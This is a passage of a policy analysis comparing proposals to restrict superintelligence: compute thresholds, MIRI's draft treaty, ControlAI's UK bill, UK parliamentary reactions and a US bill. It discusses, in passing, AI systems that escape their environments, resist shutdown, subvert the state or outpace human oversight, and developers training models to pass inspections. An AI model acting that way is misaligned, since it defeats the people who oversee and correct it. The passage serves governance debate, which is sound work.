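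Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would automatically account for better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but warned that using loss has drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would respond by relying more on that stage, despite its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. A regulator could use loss as a second trigger, but it would still want a measure it can calculate in advance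 from the number of chips and the length of the run.

ControlAI does not expect hardware controls to be enough. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an article for the group, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because developers could still build dangerous AI without them. They call for a prohibition on superintelligence itself.

### Two proposals with caps

Two other proposals set limits that no developer may exceed.

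| Proposal | Training | Hardware | Response to better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's 2025 briefs | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, no cap | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | Board can change the thresholds |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Monitoring of clusters from 16 H100s | Limits on research, adjustable thresholds |
| Keep the Future Human | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | No more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run a model, about 100,000 H100s | Agency can lower the limits |

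*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI's technical governance team, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the size at which ControlAI would first require a licence. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval in advance, and monitors could pause the runs. People could keep using existing models above the limit, and could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The draft also allows for possible exceptions, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

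MIRI accepts that its thresholds are a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might already be enough for superintelligence. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard. But low thresholds are harder to enforce, because an inspector will notice 100,000 chips much sooner than 1,000. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

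Aguirre's cap on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Under Keep the Future Human, the US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and would set up oversight and licensing within about a year. His second limit restricts how fast anyone may run a model, so it directly addresses the computing power used after training, which a training threshold leaves out. Like ControlAI's threshold, the training cap would become less effective over time. If efficiency improved threefold a year, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²⁵ FLOP what takes 10²⁷ today. That run would be far below the cap unless the agency had lowered it.

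The draft agreement's restrictions on research are meant to slow the ageing of the compute thresholds. Monitors would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement came into force, so a developer who used a newer one would be in breach even if the training run was within the permitted size. ControlAI could add a cap like Aguirre's to its licences without changing much else in Phase 0, but adding MIRI's limits on research would restrict human researchers, whom Miotti wants to leave free to improve AI.

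## Could governments pass and enforce these measures?

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to prohibit superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gives the title as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI's published draft is titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill appears to keep the draft's definition of superintelligence, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes almost word for word in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

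### What the draft bill would ban

The definition describes a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't mention the system's intelligence, so a court would not have to decide, as it would under the 2025 briefs, whose intelligence counts or which tasks are general.

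The new wording also covers different systems. An AI that outdid every scientist but posed no threat to the state would be legal. The wording might still ban a hacking tool that could do nothing except disable police communications across the country. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overcome the British state, so prosecutors would have to argue from its lesser abilities. Their case would depend heavily on how the draft treats "ASI precursors", the things that bring superintelligence closer.

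Precursor *resources* are measurable inputs such as computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, who would have to record who uses their chips, how much and, if known, for what purpose. The draft contains no FLOP figure and gives priority to suppliers with a large share of the national total, a criterion that doesn't go out of date as chips improve.

Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering training data and not rewarding behaviour that shows them during training.

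Precursor *accelerants* are research aims that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and bans it.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligence, or helps to, could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of its models, data and hardware. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence.

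These offences apply to systems far less capable than superintelligence, because work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A security firm that trained an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, would seem to be committing a crime. The law would be less clear for a company that only wanted its model to program better. If the model also became much better at hacking, the court would presume a substantial risk and then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Such cases would be common. Tests by the AI Security Institute, cited in Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), found that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A strict court could therefore turn the bill into a near-moratorium on better general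 models.

### The "material autonomy" test

The ban on automated research applies only to AI systems that act with "material autonomy". A system does so if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

When an engineer who has already chosen the method asks a model to write part of a training script, the model is not acting with material autonomy. If the model proposes a new way of training the network, the engineer can stay within the law by approving it before the run. Miotti's question of whether the model helped "considerably" no longer matters. An agent that runs research with nobody approving its choices clearly acts with material autonomy, and the people who set it to work would face the same penalties as people who build a superintelligence.

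By this test, much of the AI-led research that Anthropic described in 2026 might be legal, because people supervise it. Its legality would depend on whether they approve each stage beforehand or only look at the results.

An employee could still satisfy the test by approving every step without reading it. ControlAI's draft closes this loophole elsewhere by telling courts to disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when they decide whether a system has a precursor skill. Parliament could add the same wording to the test for research, which lacks it.

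In other ways the ban is broader than the original policy. It includes autonomous design of AI chips, which Miotti had said Phase 0 would allow. It also covers work towards autonomous research, so a company could break the law before its agent ran any experiments. But the ban would take effect only once the Home Secretary issued regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for them.

### How the draft differs from Phase 0

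| Measure | Phase 0 in the 2025 briefs | ControlAI's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban, defined by human intelligence | Ban, defined by threat to the state |
| AIs improving AIs | Ban | Ban on research with material autonomy |
| Escape from the assigned environment | Ban | No separate ban, but hacking is a precursor skill |
| AI without a safety case | Ban | No safety case, but compulsory precautions |
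| Licences | For training, computing facilities and applications | None |
| Computing power | Thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Monitoring, with no figure |
| Regulator | Built on the AI safety institutes | Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement to a public authority |
| Treaty | None, though the 2024 plan included one | Duty to seek one |

Without licences, a developer would not need anyone's approval before starting a very large training run. Officials might learn of it from the suppliers' records, but they would have to decide whether to look into it.

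The ban on unbounded AI puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the draft also moves much of that burden to the government. The Home Secretary must explain to Parliament what threat each precaution addresses and why the precautions restrict no more than they need to. A developer could follow all the precautions without knowing what its model can do.

The draft makes up for some of this with strong inspection powers. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the company watch or keep the results, which would make it harder for the company to train its models to pass. The Home Secretary could also suspend work that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could give orders even to a company that had broken no rule, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous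 level of a precursor skill. These orders would last up to six months and be renewable, and disobeying one could mean two years in prison. The draft provides no appeal against either power, so a company could challenge their use only through judicial review.

It also leaves these decisions with a politician, the Home Secretary, who could hand enforcement to another body but would remain responsible for it. ControlAI's US brief instead proposed commissioners from both parties, to keep the regulator at some distance from the government of the day.

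In ControlAI's 2026 post against data centre bans, Leahy and Alfour argue that a country can sensibly ban superintelligence on its own, because a system that nobody can control threatens the state that hosts it. They oppose the United States alone giving up precursors, such as computing power and current AI systems, because armies, scientists and businesses all use them and China would have no reason to stop developing its own. They argue that limits on precursors should come through treaties that take effect only when enough countries have joined.

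The draft fits this ranking on computing power, which it only monitors. It fits less well on precursor skills and automated research, which Britain would restrict whatever other countries did. The 2025 briefs also proposed introducing national licences without waiting for other countries.

### The bill's prospects

The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation. Such bills very rarely pass without government support and parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that, on the day he presented the bill, the government said it was not the "right approach" but that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister,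 Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, is set for 13 November, according to Stan.

The government had already resisted the idea in January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use, and that she could not speculate about further legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that being competitive in AI would keep the country "safest of all". Lord Clement-Jones had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. This is a good argument against relying only on sector regulators, who don't see a system until a hospital or bank is using it. But the Foreign Office gave the same answer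 about the point of use on 28 September (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Peers who shared Hunt's worry doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the US would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and might obstruct others. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that nobody could enforce one. He suggested that the government consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and requiring companies to let it test their models, which they now do voluntarily.

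At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave another reason for not legislating. He said the UK had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer for copying their work without permission, but training on it is unlikely to be a crime, and a developer with licences for its data may train any model it likes. The shortage of data centres is not a reliable safeguard either, since Lloyd had told the Lords in January that the government was speeding up their construction.

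Burnham's own position moved considerably in November. He told a committee of MPs on the 30th that AI able to build itself without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", a fear very close to the one behind Phase 0's ban on AIs improving AIs. The AI Security Institute had just written to him that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement:

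- people stay in control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham has not proposed a prohibition, licences or penalties. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Compulsory inspection seems to be the part of Phase 0 most likely to be adopted in the UK, since Burnham's proposal points towards it and even Tarassenko, who opposes a moratorium, wants the government to consider it.

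### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that is in some ways closer to Phase 0 than ControlAI's own draft. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until regulations are in place, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The pause makes the bill stricter than Phase 0, which would let licensed companies continue.

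Unlike the UK draft, the US bill would also create a specialised agency. Senator Sanders's office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Miotti wanted much the same for models able to escape. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty".

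Pinsent Masons thinks the bill is unlikely to make much progress because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour AI development. The US government did intervene in 2026, but it used export controls and access to models before their release, neither of which needed a new act of Congress. Access before release lets officials examine a model that already exists, whereas Phase 0 would have them judge the developer's plan before training begins. That difference matters a great deal if the danger can arise inside the laboratory.

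### Enforcement abroad

A British ban would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in another country. The draft covers only activities in the UK, including projects for which a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. Google DeepMind, which is based in the UK, might break the law by running a project from its British offices on chips in the United States, but it could avoid this by moving the researchers and managers abroad too.

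Lord Markham argued in the Lords that a "one-sided moratorium" would be worse than none. He expects whoever builds superintelligence first to win everything, and he would worry more about North Korea or al-Qaeda doing so than about the West. He also thinks superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, though nobody has yet shown that a small group could build it with few chips. His argument depends on the winner keeping control of the superintelligence. If Miotti is right that no one could control it, building it first would bring no advantage, and Britain would lose none by banning it.

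Leahy and Alfour propose a conditional treaty so that no country has to fear being the only one to stop. Countries that signed would give up nothing until enough others had joined, and then all of them would inspect one another. Some AI developers say they want something similar. Hunt told the Lords that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries followed. But a conditional treaty still gives a country that expects to win the AI race no reason to sign, which was Giftson T's objection to Phase 0's treaty.

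ControlAI hopes that a domestic ban will help to start such an agreement. Hunt's best example of a country leading in this way was the Warnock committee, which proposed that British scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit later shaped practice around the world, but no country stood to gain military power by exceeding it. The draft bill would at least require the government to seek an agreement, with ministerial meetings every six months and a report to Parliament on its negotiating aims. Burnham could start seeking one without the bill, because the UK chairs the G20 in 2027 and both the United States and China are members.

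Any agreement would be hardest to enforce in China. According to a 2025 analysis of how Phase 0 might work there, Chinese regulators lack independence and local officials protect local firms. A national regulator might want to close a dangerous project and still fail because the city that hosts it depends on the jobs and taxes. Foreign inspectors would help if China let them in.

As noted in the same analysis, a state that can make its own chips loses less by breaking the agreement. That weakens one of the main punishments Leahy and Alfour propose, export controls on countries that build data centres above an agreed size. They would also use sanctions, tariffs and trade embargoes, which could still hurt China badly but would be costly for the countries imposing them. They assert a right of self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence, but using it against China or the United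 States would risk war with a nuclear power.
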